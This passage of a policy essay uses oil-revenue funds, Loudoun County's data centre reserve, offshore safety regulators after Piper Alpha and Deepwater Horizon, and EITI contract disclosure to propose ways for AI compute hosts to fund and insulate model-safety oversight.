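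This was an obsolescing bargain in which the lender lost its power. Before construction, Chad needed the bank's approval to get a pipeline that cost about $4 billion. Once the pipeline was built and oil prices had risen, the bank could withhold little that Chad still needed. Conditions that outsiders place on a compute host might last longer, because the host keeps needing new chips. The American conditions on the Gulf's data centres rely on this continuing need, although they don't cover how the host spends its money.

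The four governments that weakened their rules all did so under financial pressure, but in different ways. Alberta repealed its deposit requirement, Chile changed its target by decree, Nauru borrowed against its savings, and Chad waited until its supervisor had lost its leverage. Legal protection as strong as Alaska's makes rules harder to weaken, but it applies only to what the text covers.

### Do funds and rules work on average?

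In *Stabilization and Savings Funds for Nonrenewable Resources* (2001), IMF economists Jeffrey Davis, Rolando Ossowski and colleagues found that spending followed resource income less closely in some countries with funds, but that creating the fund had not visibly changed how those governments spent. They suspected that governments already careful with money were more likely to create funds.

Later work found moderate benefits. Naotaka Sugawara's *From Volatility to Stability in Expenditure* (2014) studied 68 resource-rich countries from 1988 to 2012. It found that government spending was 13 percent less volatile in those with stabilisation funds, after accounting for political institutions and fiscal rules, which also reduced volatility. A 2007 study by Ghiath Shabsigh and Nadeem Ilahi compared 15 countries over 30 years and found lower inflation and steadier prices in those with oil funds.

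*Macroeconomic Stability in Resource-Rich Countries* (2016), by Elva Bova, Paulo Medas and Tigran Poghosyan, examined 48 commodity exporters from 1970 to 2014. It found that governments tended to spend more in booms and less in slumps, which makes both more extreme. It also found that fiscal rules didn't significantly reduce this tendency, but better political institutions did.

A fund therefore probably has a small effect, and a government can't rely on one to make up for weak institutions. The averages also combine very different designs, such as a fund that invests abroad and publishes its accounts and one that a finance minister can empty without telling anyone. None of these studies measured whether funds made governments firmer with the companies that paid into them.

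### Ireland's savings funds

Ireland began copying these designs in 2024, when a new law created two funds. The Future Ireland Fund receives 0.8 percent of GDP each year until 2035, and the government can't draw on it before 2041. The money should then help with the costs of an ageing population. The Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund receives €2 billion a year from 2025 to 2030 and can support public investment in a downturn.

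Ireland's two state savings funds together receive a little over €6 billion a year, or about a third of the €18.4 billion in excess corporation tax that the finance department estimated for 2025. The deposits depend on GDP rather than on the windfall, so if the windfall grows by €5 billion, the government can spend nearly all of the increase and still meet its legal duty to save. The law doesn't limit overall spending or the share of the budget that may come from a few companies. In 2021 the government set itself a limit of 5 percent a year on spending growth, but then broke it repeatedly.

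Parliament can also suspend the deposits in a serious downturn, and a later parliament could change the 2041 date. An earlier Irish fund, the National Pension Reserve Fund, dates from 2001 and was supposed to stay untouched until 2025, but during the banking crisis the government changed the law and used about €20 billion of it to rescue two banks. The savings reduced how much Ireland had to borrow, but the rule didn't keep them for pensions.

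### Loudoun County's reserve

Loudoun County adopted the stabilisation fund that its staff had proposed. The plan was to set aside about 10 percent of a year's data centre taxes, initially about $73 million, and to refill the fund within three years of any withdrawal, according to Data Center Dynamics. The supervisors created the fund in 2023 and put in $40 million in the fiscal 2025 budget, as Blue Ridge Leader's *Board of Supervisors adopts FY 25 Budget* reports. The fund held $80 million that year, and the county administrator then proposed adding $47.7 million, which would take it slightly past its target (Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*).

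A fund of about $128 million could have covered the county's past $60 million shortfall twice over. But if the $1.3 billion that the county now expects from data centres fell by 30 percent, the loss would be $390 million a year, and the fund would last only about four months. The county's revenue commissioner told Marketplace that the fund is meant to offset "blips" from mistaken estimates. Norway's fund, by comparison, could replace the state's entire petroleum income for decades.

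A less prominent policy may protect Loudoun more. The county budgets cautiously and allows any surplus to be spent only on one-time purposes, as Clifton describes in *BOS assigns $194M FY25 budget surplus to one-time priorities*. Because its running costs don't depend on the surplus, the county could easily do without it. The surplus was $259 million in fiscal 2024 and $194 million in fiscal 2025, largely because data centre equipment brought in more tax than expected. In January 2026 the supervisors' allocations of the fiscal 2025 surplus included $25 million for the county's general reserve and $45 million for a construction contingency fund.

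Loudoun County is also using more tax revenue for construction. Its six-year building plan draws $1.25 billion from local taxes, up from $903 million in the plan two years earlier, while borrowing has barely changed, according to the residents' group Loudoun Coalition. Louisa County paid for $30 million of capital projects in cash this year, according to Cville Right Now. Spending revenue this way resembles Botswana's policy and has the same weakness, because a new school needs teachers for as long as it stays open. Loudoun's current budget adds 234 staff positions, by the coalition's count.

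### A worked example: a 10 percent cap

A stricter rule would limit how much of a county's running costs data centres may pay for. Suppose a county collects $1.8 billion a year from other sources and $1.2 billion from data centres. Without a rule it spends all $3 billion on running costs, so data centres pay for 40 percent. Under a 10 percent cap, the other revenue has to cover at least 90 percent:

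largest running budget = other revenue ÷ 0.9 = $1.8 billion ÷ 0.9 = $2 billion

Data centre revenue covers $200 million of this, and the county saves the remaining $1 billion. That revenue then falls by 30 percent, to $840 million.

| | No rule | 10 percent cap |
|---|---|---|
| Running budget before the fall | $3.00 billion | $2.00 billion |
| Saved each year before the fall | None | $1.00 billion |
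| Running budget after the fall | $2.64 billion | $2.00 billion |
| Saved each year after the fall | None | $0.64 billion |
| Cut in running budget | 12% | None |

The county without a rule would have to raise its other revenue by 20 percent to avoid the cut. A reserve like Loudoun's, equal to 10 percent of data centre revenue, would cover $120 million of the $360 million loss in the first year and nothing afterwards. The county with the cap wouldn't have to cut its running budget until data centre revenue had fallen by more than 83 percent.

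Even after the fall, though, the county without a rule spends $640 million a year more on services than the one with the cap, and its residents might reasonably prefer that. After ten years, the capped county would have saved $10 billion, before any investment returns, and could spend 3 percent of that, or $300 million, every year without using up the fund.

The cap is easiest to adopt before a county's first data centre opens, because the county gives up only money it has never had. A county that already spends $3 billion would have to cut a third of its services or raise its other revenue by half. It could instead freeze its running costs and reach the cap in a little over ten years if other revenue grew by 4 percent a year, but inflation would erode its services in the meantime. The chance to act early passed quickly in neighbouring Prince William County, where one supervisor, Yesli Vega,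 complained that the county had spent "every penny" of the $550 million it received, according to Planetizen's *Data centers can bring in millions in tax revenue*.

The cap could also make the government less afraid of an operator's departure. In the earlier example, a safety rule was worth $50 million a year to the host. With no cap and $1.2 billion at stake, a government would drop the rule once the chance of losing the industry passed about 4 percent. If it cared only about its running budget, the cap would reduce the stake to $200 million and raise the break-even chance to 25 percent. But a government that valued its savings as highly as its services would still have $1.2 billion to lose, so the cap wouldn't change its decision.

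### What savings can't buy

Saving the revenue makes a government less dependent, but it doesn't give a regulator the skill to test a model or the legal power to demand access to it. Money can help a regulator gain the skill. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax on the AI industry could steadily fund oversight, which is often short of money and has to compete with companies for experts. But the funding would be only as steady as the industry's tax payments, and the agency's budget would then depend on the companies it inspects.

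A fund could solve that problem. An agency that costs $50 million a year needs about $1.7 billion invested at a 3 percent return. The county in the example would save that much in 20 months. The agency's staff could then refuse an operator's request without worrying about next year's budget, as long as the legislature left the fund alone.

Legal power has to come from legislation. Norway regulates its oil industry through separate laws and agencies created to enforce them, and the fund plays no part in this. Saving all its revenue from data centres would not by itself give Loudoun County the right to ask which models run inside them.

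## How oil producers kept safety regulators independent and contracts public

Britain, Norway and the United States have all earned large sums from offshore oil, and in each country the officials who managed the resource once regulated the safety of offshore crews too. Britain and the United States ended this arrangement after disasters, and both held public inquiries into what had gone wrong. A country that hosts AI compute would repeat the arrangement if the ministry that recruits data centres also judged the models that run in them.

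### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, started a pump without knowing that maintenance work on it was unfinished. Gas leaked and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas, which fed the fire, and 167 men died.

The government asked Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to investigate. In his November 1990 report, he put most of the blame on Occidental, the platform's operator. According to Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, Cullen found that the company took a superficial attitude to major risks, had not prepared for a large emergency and often ignored its own permit system for maintenance.

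Cullen also criticised the Department of Energy, whose inspections he called "superficial to the point of being of little use as a test of safety". The same division of the department issued licences to produce oil and enforced the safety rules. In 1980, a government committee had considered moving safety enforcement elsewhere. The majority decided against it, but two members warned in dissent that the regulator and the industry might have "shared values and membership of closed groups".

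Cullen recommended giving the job to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated industrial safety on land. Later accounts often cite the conflict of interest as the reason. Scott and Bunn (2018) write in *Piper Alpha* that the department was unsuitable because of its other responsibilities. But the energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that Cullen had not based his recommendation on independence and had found no evidence that the department put production before safety (Hansard, 1990).

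Wakeham was defending his own department, but the findings his opponents quoted from Cullen also concern neglect more than favouritism. Inspectors were too few, badly trained and badly led. The opposition's Frank Dobson said in a March 1991 debate that six full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations at the time of the disaster (Hansard, 1991). Wakeham had counted 60 inspectors in November 1990, presumably using a broader definition. He had also raised their pay by 23 percent because the department faced stiff competition for their skills, as an AI regulator would.

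A conflict of interest can lead a ministry to neglect safety even if nobody tells inspectors to be lenient with a platform, because a ministry that judges itself by output has little reason to ask for more inspectors. Dobson pointed out that energy ministers described their department's main achievements to Parliament three times between 1983 and 1985, in a total of 2,405 words, without using the word "safety". This suggests that the conflict of interest mattered, although ministries with nothing to gain from an industry also neglect safety.

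### Britain's regulator after the move

The HSE took over in April 1991 with about 100 offshore staff. A year later it had 226, including 108 inspectors, and planned to reach about 400 by 1994, according to *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* by the division's head (Barrell, 1992). The government promised to raise the division's budget from £13 million in 1990–91 to £35 million in 1994–95.

The method of regulation changed too. Inspectors had mostly checked equipment against detailed rules, but now each operator had to write a "safety case", a document that identifies every hazard that could cause a major accident and shows how the operator has reduced the risk. An installation could not operate until the HSE had accepted its safety case.

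The best statistical evidence on the results comes from *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, in which Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp studied oil and gas leaks, the kind of event that began the Piper Alpha disaster. Leaks fell by 3.2 percent a year from 1995 to 2011, or about 40 percent in total, after adjustment for the number of installations and their age, type, location and water depth.

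This evidence only weakly supports having an independent regulator. The study has no data from before the move and no comparison with a country that kept the old arrangement. When the economists added the oil price to their main model, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant. Even a robust trend wouldn't show how much the regulator's independence contributed, because the extra staff and safety cases arrived at about the same time and equipment was improving anyway.

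In a programme that the HSE reported on in 2007, its inspectors examined about 100 installations and found continuing problems. Paterson recounts that maintenance varied widely, even between installations run by the same company, and that some pipes and valves were deteriorating. The HSE could at least publish such findings without embarrassing a ministry responsible for production.

The companies also kept other ways to influence the rules. In *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, Woolfson argued that the companies had effectively vetoed a series of regulations in negotiations with the new regulator. He also described a confidential note of a meeting where the energy minister, Tim Eggar, urged the companies to look for more rules to remove. Eggar later joined the boards of two oil-related companies.

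### Deepwater Horizon

From 1982, a single agency in the United States, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and regulated the safety of their drilling. On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked oil for almost three months.

The presidential commission that investigated the spill was more explicit than Cullen about the conflict of interest. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, it found that the agency's "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" clashed with its duty to keep drilling safe. The agency also lacked technical expertise and adequate rules. Its funding had stayed flat for two decades while deepwater drilling grew rapidly, according to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research association.

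The Deepwater Horizon commission blamed the blowout itself on mistakes by BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. According to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, it thought these mistakes cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry. ThinkProgress' *Spill Commission* reports that the commission also criticised the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied for more drilling while its committees wrote technical safety standards. A compute host could create a similar conflict of interest by relying on safety tests that AI developers design for themselves.

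The government began to break up the agency within weeks of the blowout. It moved royalty collection to a separate office in 2010, and in 2011 it divided the remaining work between one bureau for leasing and another for safety. A compute host also has to collect revenue, decide who may build, and police safety.

There is little evidence that the split made drilling safer. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that reorganising the safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. Inspectors carried out about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, but that count does not measure how safe drilling was.

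On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum recombined leasing and safety in a new Marine Minerals Administration. Royalty collection stays separate. In his order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, he argued that the two bureaus had duplicated each other's managers and computer systems, and that reviews had traced the disaster mainly to the companies' operational failures and not to the old agency's structure. The commission's findings only partly support him, because it blamed the companies for the blowout but blamed the conflict of interest for weak oversight.

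Democrats and environmentalists say the merger reverses an important reform (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Three members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office to examine whether it removes the "firewall" between developing the resource and policing it (Rep. Huffman's office, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). The administration has also proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by 20 percent. The bureaus had already lost scores of people while their duties grew (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*).

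The United States kept oil leasing separate from safety regulation for less than fifteen years. An interior secretary had separated them by order, and a later secretary was able to reverse that the same way. Britain put the HSE's new powers into an act of Parliament, which a minister can't repeal alone.

### Norway's three bodies

In 1972, before oil had made it rich, Norway divided responsibility for oil among three bodies. A state company, Statoil (now Equinor), took part in production. A ministry set policy and awarded licences. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate supervised the companies and gave the ministry technical advice, so the ministry could check Statoil's claims without relying on Statoil's engineers.

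This division separated the company from its regulator, but the directorate still handled both safety and oilfield management. To limit the conflict, it answered to the ministry responsible for labour on safety and to the petroleum ministry on everything else. In 2004 the government moved safety to a separate agency, the Petroleum Safety Authority, now called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority.

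Norway's record has flaws. In 1980, after the first division of roles, the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating hostel for oil workers, capsized and 123 people died. In 2019 Norway's auditor general found that the separate safety authority had only a limited effect on how companies managed safety and was slow to use its stronger powers.

Development agencies have considered recommending the Norwegian model to other oil producers. *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* (Thurber, Hults and Heller, 2011) compared ten countries, including Norway, Brazil, Angola and Saudi Arabia, to see whether the model would work elsewhere. It concluded that a country can develop its oil successfully without separating the roles, and that the best arrangement depends on the country's institutional capacity (how able its officials are) and on whether its leaders face real political competition.

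| Conditions in the country | What worked for oil |
|---|---|
| Able officials and strong political competition | Separate bodies for business, policy and regulation |
| A leader without serious rivals | Often a single body, though a change of leader could undo its success |
| Weak officials | Possibly a single body, until the officials gain experience |
| Weak officials and strong political competition | Nothing worked easily, since no one could keep unified control and separation was hard to carry out |

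The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Institutional design in low capacity oil hotspots* applies the same reasoning to new producers, such as Sierra Leone and Timor-Leste, and warns that lessons from Norway may not suit them. *Norway's Evolving Champion*, a study of Statoil, argues that even Norway's success depended on much more than the formula.

Thurber and his co-authors measured how well each country developed its oil, not how safely. A single body under an unchallenged ruler can drill wells on time, and might well build a 5-gigawatt data centre campus on time, but it might not shut down a profitable well or stop a training run because an inspector was worried. The case for separating the roles is therefore stronger for safety than for production. But the warning about weak officials still applies, because a separate regulator would achieve very little if none of its staff could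 test a model.

### Publishing payments and contracts

An independent regulator can still become lenient, and outsiders will notice only if they have information. Oil and mining countries have tried to provide some through the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which the British government launched in the early 2000s. More than 50 countries now take part.

Under the rules of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, companies report what they paid to the government, the government reports what it received, and an independent administrator compares the figures. If the companies report $100 million and the treasury reports $92 million, somebody has to explain the $8 million gap. In each country, a committee of officials, companies and civil society groups oversees the process. Since 2021, member countries have also had to publish any oil, gas or mining contract they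 sign or amend.

Companies often object to publishing their contracts, saying they contain commercial secrets, but the IMF's guide to transparency in resource revenue notes that others in the industry usually learn the terms soon after signing. Secrecy then mostly keeps the terms from citizens and from other governments about to negotiate with the same company.

Disclosure has exposed missing revenue and violations of the law. Nigeria's audits for 1999 to 2008 identified about $9.8 billion that the state should have received, and the government recovered $2.4 billion of it. In 2013, auditors working for Liberia's national EITI body examined 68 contracts for minerals, oil, timber and farmland and found that officials had fully followed the law in only two.

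Comparisons between countries are less encouraging. Caitlin Corrigan found in 2014 that the initiative seemed to reduce the harm that resource wealth does to incomes and to the quality of policymaking, but had little effect on corruption or democracy. In 2016 Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues found that the first 16 countries to comply fully did no better on most measures than they had before, or than other countries did. However, a 2017 study by Elissaios Papyrakis and colleagues found that mineral-rich countries tended to become more corrupt over time, and that membership seemed to protect them against this.

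These studies are hard to interpret because governments choose whether to join the initiative. A member may have been reforming already, or may only want to please its lenders. Siri Aas Rustad, Philippe Le Billon and Päivi Lujala reviewed the evidence in 2017 and found that the initiative had done best at making transparency an international norm, but they saw little sign of wider social benefits.

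Citizens also need the freedom to use what their government publishes. Azerbaijan became the first country to comply fully with the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative in 2009, and left in 2017 after the initiative's board suspended it over its treatment of civil society groups. Its oil accounts had been public for years, but people who questioned them could be taken to court.

### Designs for compute hosts

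No host has tried the following five designs on AI compute. Each has a precedent in another industry, and some build on existing proposals for AI. The table separates these precedents and proposals from the steps we infer for compute hosts.

| Design | Existing precedent or proposal | Inference for compute hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety body | Offshore safety in Britain and Norway | Keep model testing away from officials who recruit data centres |
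| Steady funding | Faivre and Cen's proposed tax on AI to pay for oversight | Charge for capacity in use, not for new approvals |
| Published contracts | EITI rules for oil, gas and mining | Make a hosting contract take effect only when the host publishes it |
| Safety exemptions | United Nations principles for investment contracts | Cover future rules on dangerous AI models |
| Shared inspectors | Nuclear inspections by Argentina and Brazil | Pool model testers among several small hosts |

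#### A safety body outside the investment ministry

A body under a ministry with no investment targets, such as justice or labour, would have the power to inspect data centres and demand test results. Officials who recruit data centres could comment on its decisions, but only in writing and in public. Its head would serve a fixed term, as the Deepwater Horizon commission proposed for the American safety regulator. The host would put these rules in law so that no single minister could reverse them.

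Under this design, Saudi Arabia would give any future power to test models to a body other than the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which also promotes the industry. An American state might give that power to the attorney general's office, since it already enforces most state AI laws.

But a monarchy could adopt this design in full without changing anything, because the ruling family would control both bodies. Britain's move mattered partly because ministers had to defend the regulator's record to an opposition seeking to replace them. Where no such opposition exists, the conditions that foreign governments attach to chip exports may restrain the host more than a new agency would.

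#### Funding that doesn't depend on new sites

The Deepwater Horizon commission recommended that fees on offshore leases help fund a safety agency, according to JURIST's *National Commission on BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill releases final report* (2011). The host's choice of what to charge for matters, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a safety agency costs $50 million a year. Its host has 2,000 megawatts of data centres and approves another 500 megawatts in a typical year. It could raise the money in two ways:

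fee on new sites = $50 million ÷ 500 megawatts = $100,000 per megawatt, once

fee on sites in use = $50 million ÷ 2,000 megawatts = $25,000 per megawatt, every year

If the agency blocks a 500-megawatt project under the first system, it loses its entire budget for the year. Under the second, it gives up $12.5 million a year in future fees but keeps the $50 million it needs. Operators could easily afford the yearly fee. A 100-megawatt site would pay $2.5 million. Over twelve years, at the 6 percent discount rate in the Carnegie model, those payments are worth about $21 million today, or 0.2 percent of the site's estimated value.

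The second system still gives the agency a financial interest in the sites it inspects. If one company ran half of the host's capacity, closing its data centres would cost the agency half of its income. If one company ran all of it, the agency could lose its entire income. General tax revenue or an invested fund would have to cover such losses, but a legislature could refuse to provide the tax revenue and could spend the fund on other things.

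#### Published hosting contracts

A host could adopt a rule like Slovakia's. Since 2011, most public contracts there have taken effect only after they are published. An operator in a hurry would then want the contract published quickly. The published text would include the tax terms, any promises about power and water, any limits on future regulation, and the host's rights to inspect the site and its records. Floor plans and customers' data would stay secret.

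For AI safety, the clauses on regulation and inspection matter most. A host's promise never to test models would be hard to defend if voters and foreign governments could read it. Publication would also help other hosts negotiate, because an operator that builds in ten places knows the terms of all ten deals, while each host knows only its own. A county that saw its neighbour had obtained inspection rights would have good reason to ask for them too. Secrecy agreements now often prevent hosts from sharing their terms.

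The record of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) suggests that publishing compute contracts might have little effect. Most studies found that publication did little to reduce corruption, even though people care a great deal about stolen oil money. Fewer residents will read a clause about records of training runs. The most attentive readers might be operators, who could start their next negotiation from the most generous published contract. They can already do this with their own contracts, but publication would also show them their competitors' terms.

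#### Safety exemptions from stabilisation clauses

A host that promises an operator stable rules, in what is called a stabilisation clause, could exempt safety rules from the promise. In 2011 John Ruggie, the UN special representative on business and human rights, proposed in his principles for investment contracts that these clauses shouldn't hinder a state's genuine efforts to protect people through laws that apply to everyone.

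Companies can accept such a limit even after signing a contract. In 2000 a group of companies led by BP signed agreements with Azerbaijan, Georgia and Turkey for an oil pipeline from Baku to the Mediterranean coast. The agreements entitled the companies to compensation if new laws upset the project's finances. Human rights groups objected that this could penalise a government for protecting workers or residents. In 2003 the companies made a legally binding promise not to claim compensation for rules on human rights, health, safety or the environment in line with international standards.

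A compute host could write a similar exemption into its first contract, so that the operator can't claim compensation for a rule that applies to all operators and aims to prevent severe harm from AI models. The exemption should also cover duties on the operator's tenants, who often own the models.

Operators have a fair reason to resist, because rules for testing frontier models are new and still changing, whereas the pipeline companies could refer to established international standards. A host short of money might escape its promise by calling an ordinary tax a "safety charge". Operators would then treat the whole contract as less reliable and ask for better terms. Requiring the host to spend such charges only on safety, or letting an arbitrator decide whether a rule is really about safety, would reduce the risk, though arbitrators who know investment law may know little about AI.

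#### Inspectors that small hosts share

A team that can test frontier models costs nearly the same however many data centres the host has. Suppose it needs 40 specialists at $400,000 each, or $16 million a year. Few small hosts could justify that alone, but five sharing a team would pay $3.2 million each. A host with 128 megawatts of data centres would cover its share with the yearly fee described above, at $25,000 per megawatt.

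In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a related international organisation that would certify whether each country regulates AI properly. A pool of inspectors for small hosts would be more modest, and could follow the joint agency that Argentina and Brazil set up in 1991, in which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. If compute hosts copied this, the people inspecting a data centre would come from countries that earn nothing from it. Other European regulators corrected Ireland's draft decisions on technology companies for much the same reason.

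Shared inspectors would also address the problem that Thurber and his co-authors found in countries with few able officials. A host country in that position wouldn't have to choose between a single body with a conflict of interest and a separate regulator that lacks experts.

An important weakness of the nuclear precedent is that small compute hosts have less to fear from one another than Argentina and Brazil did, and more reason to compete. Argentina and Brazil each worried that the other might build a bomb, so each had a strong reason to let foreign inspectors in. Among compute hosts, an inspector from a rival might be too harsh or pass on an operator's secrets, and any member could attract a large project by leaving the group. The United States could discourage this by selling advanced chips only to hosts that remain members, but the inspectors' authority would then depend on the United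 States keeping that policy.
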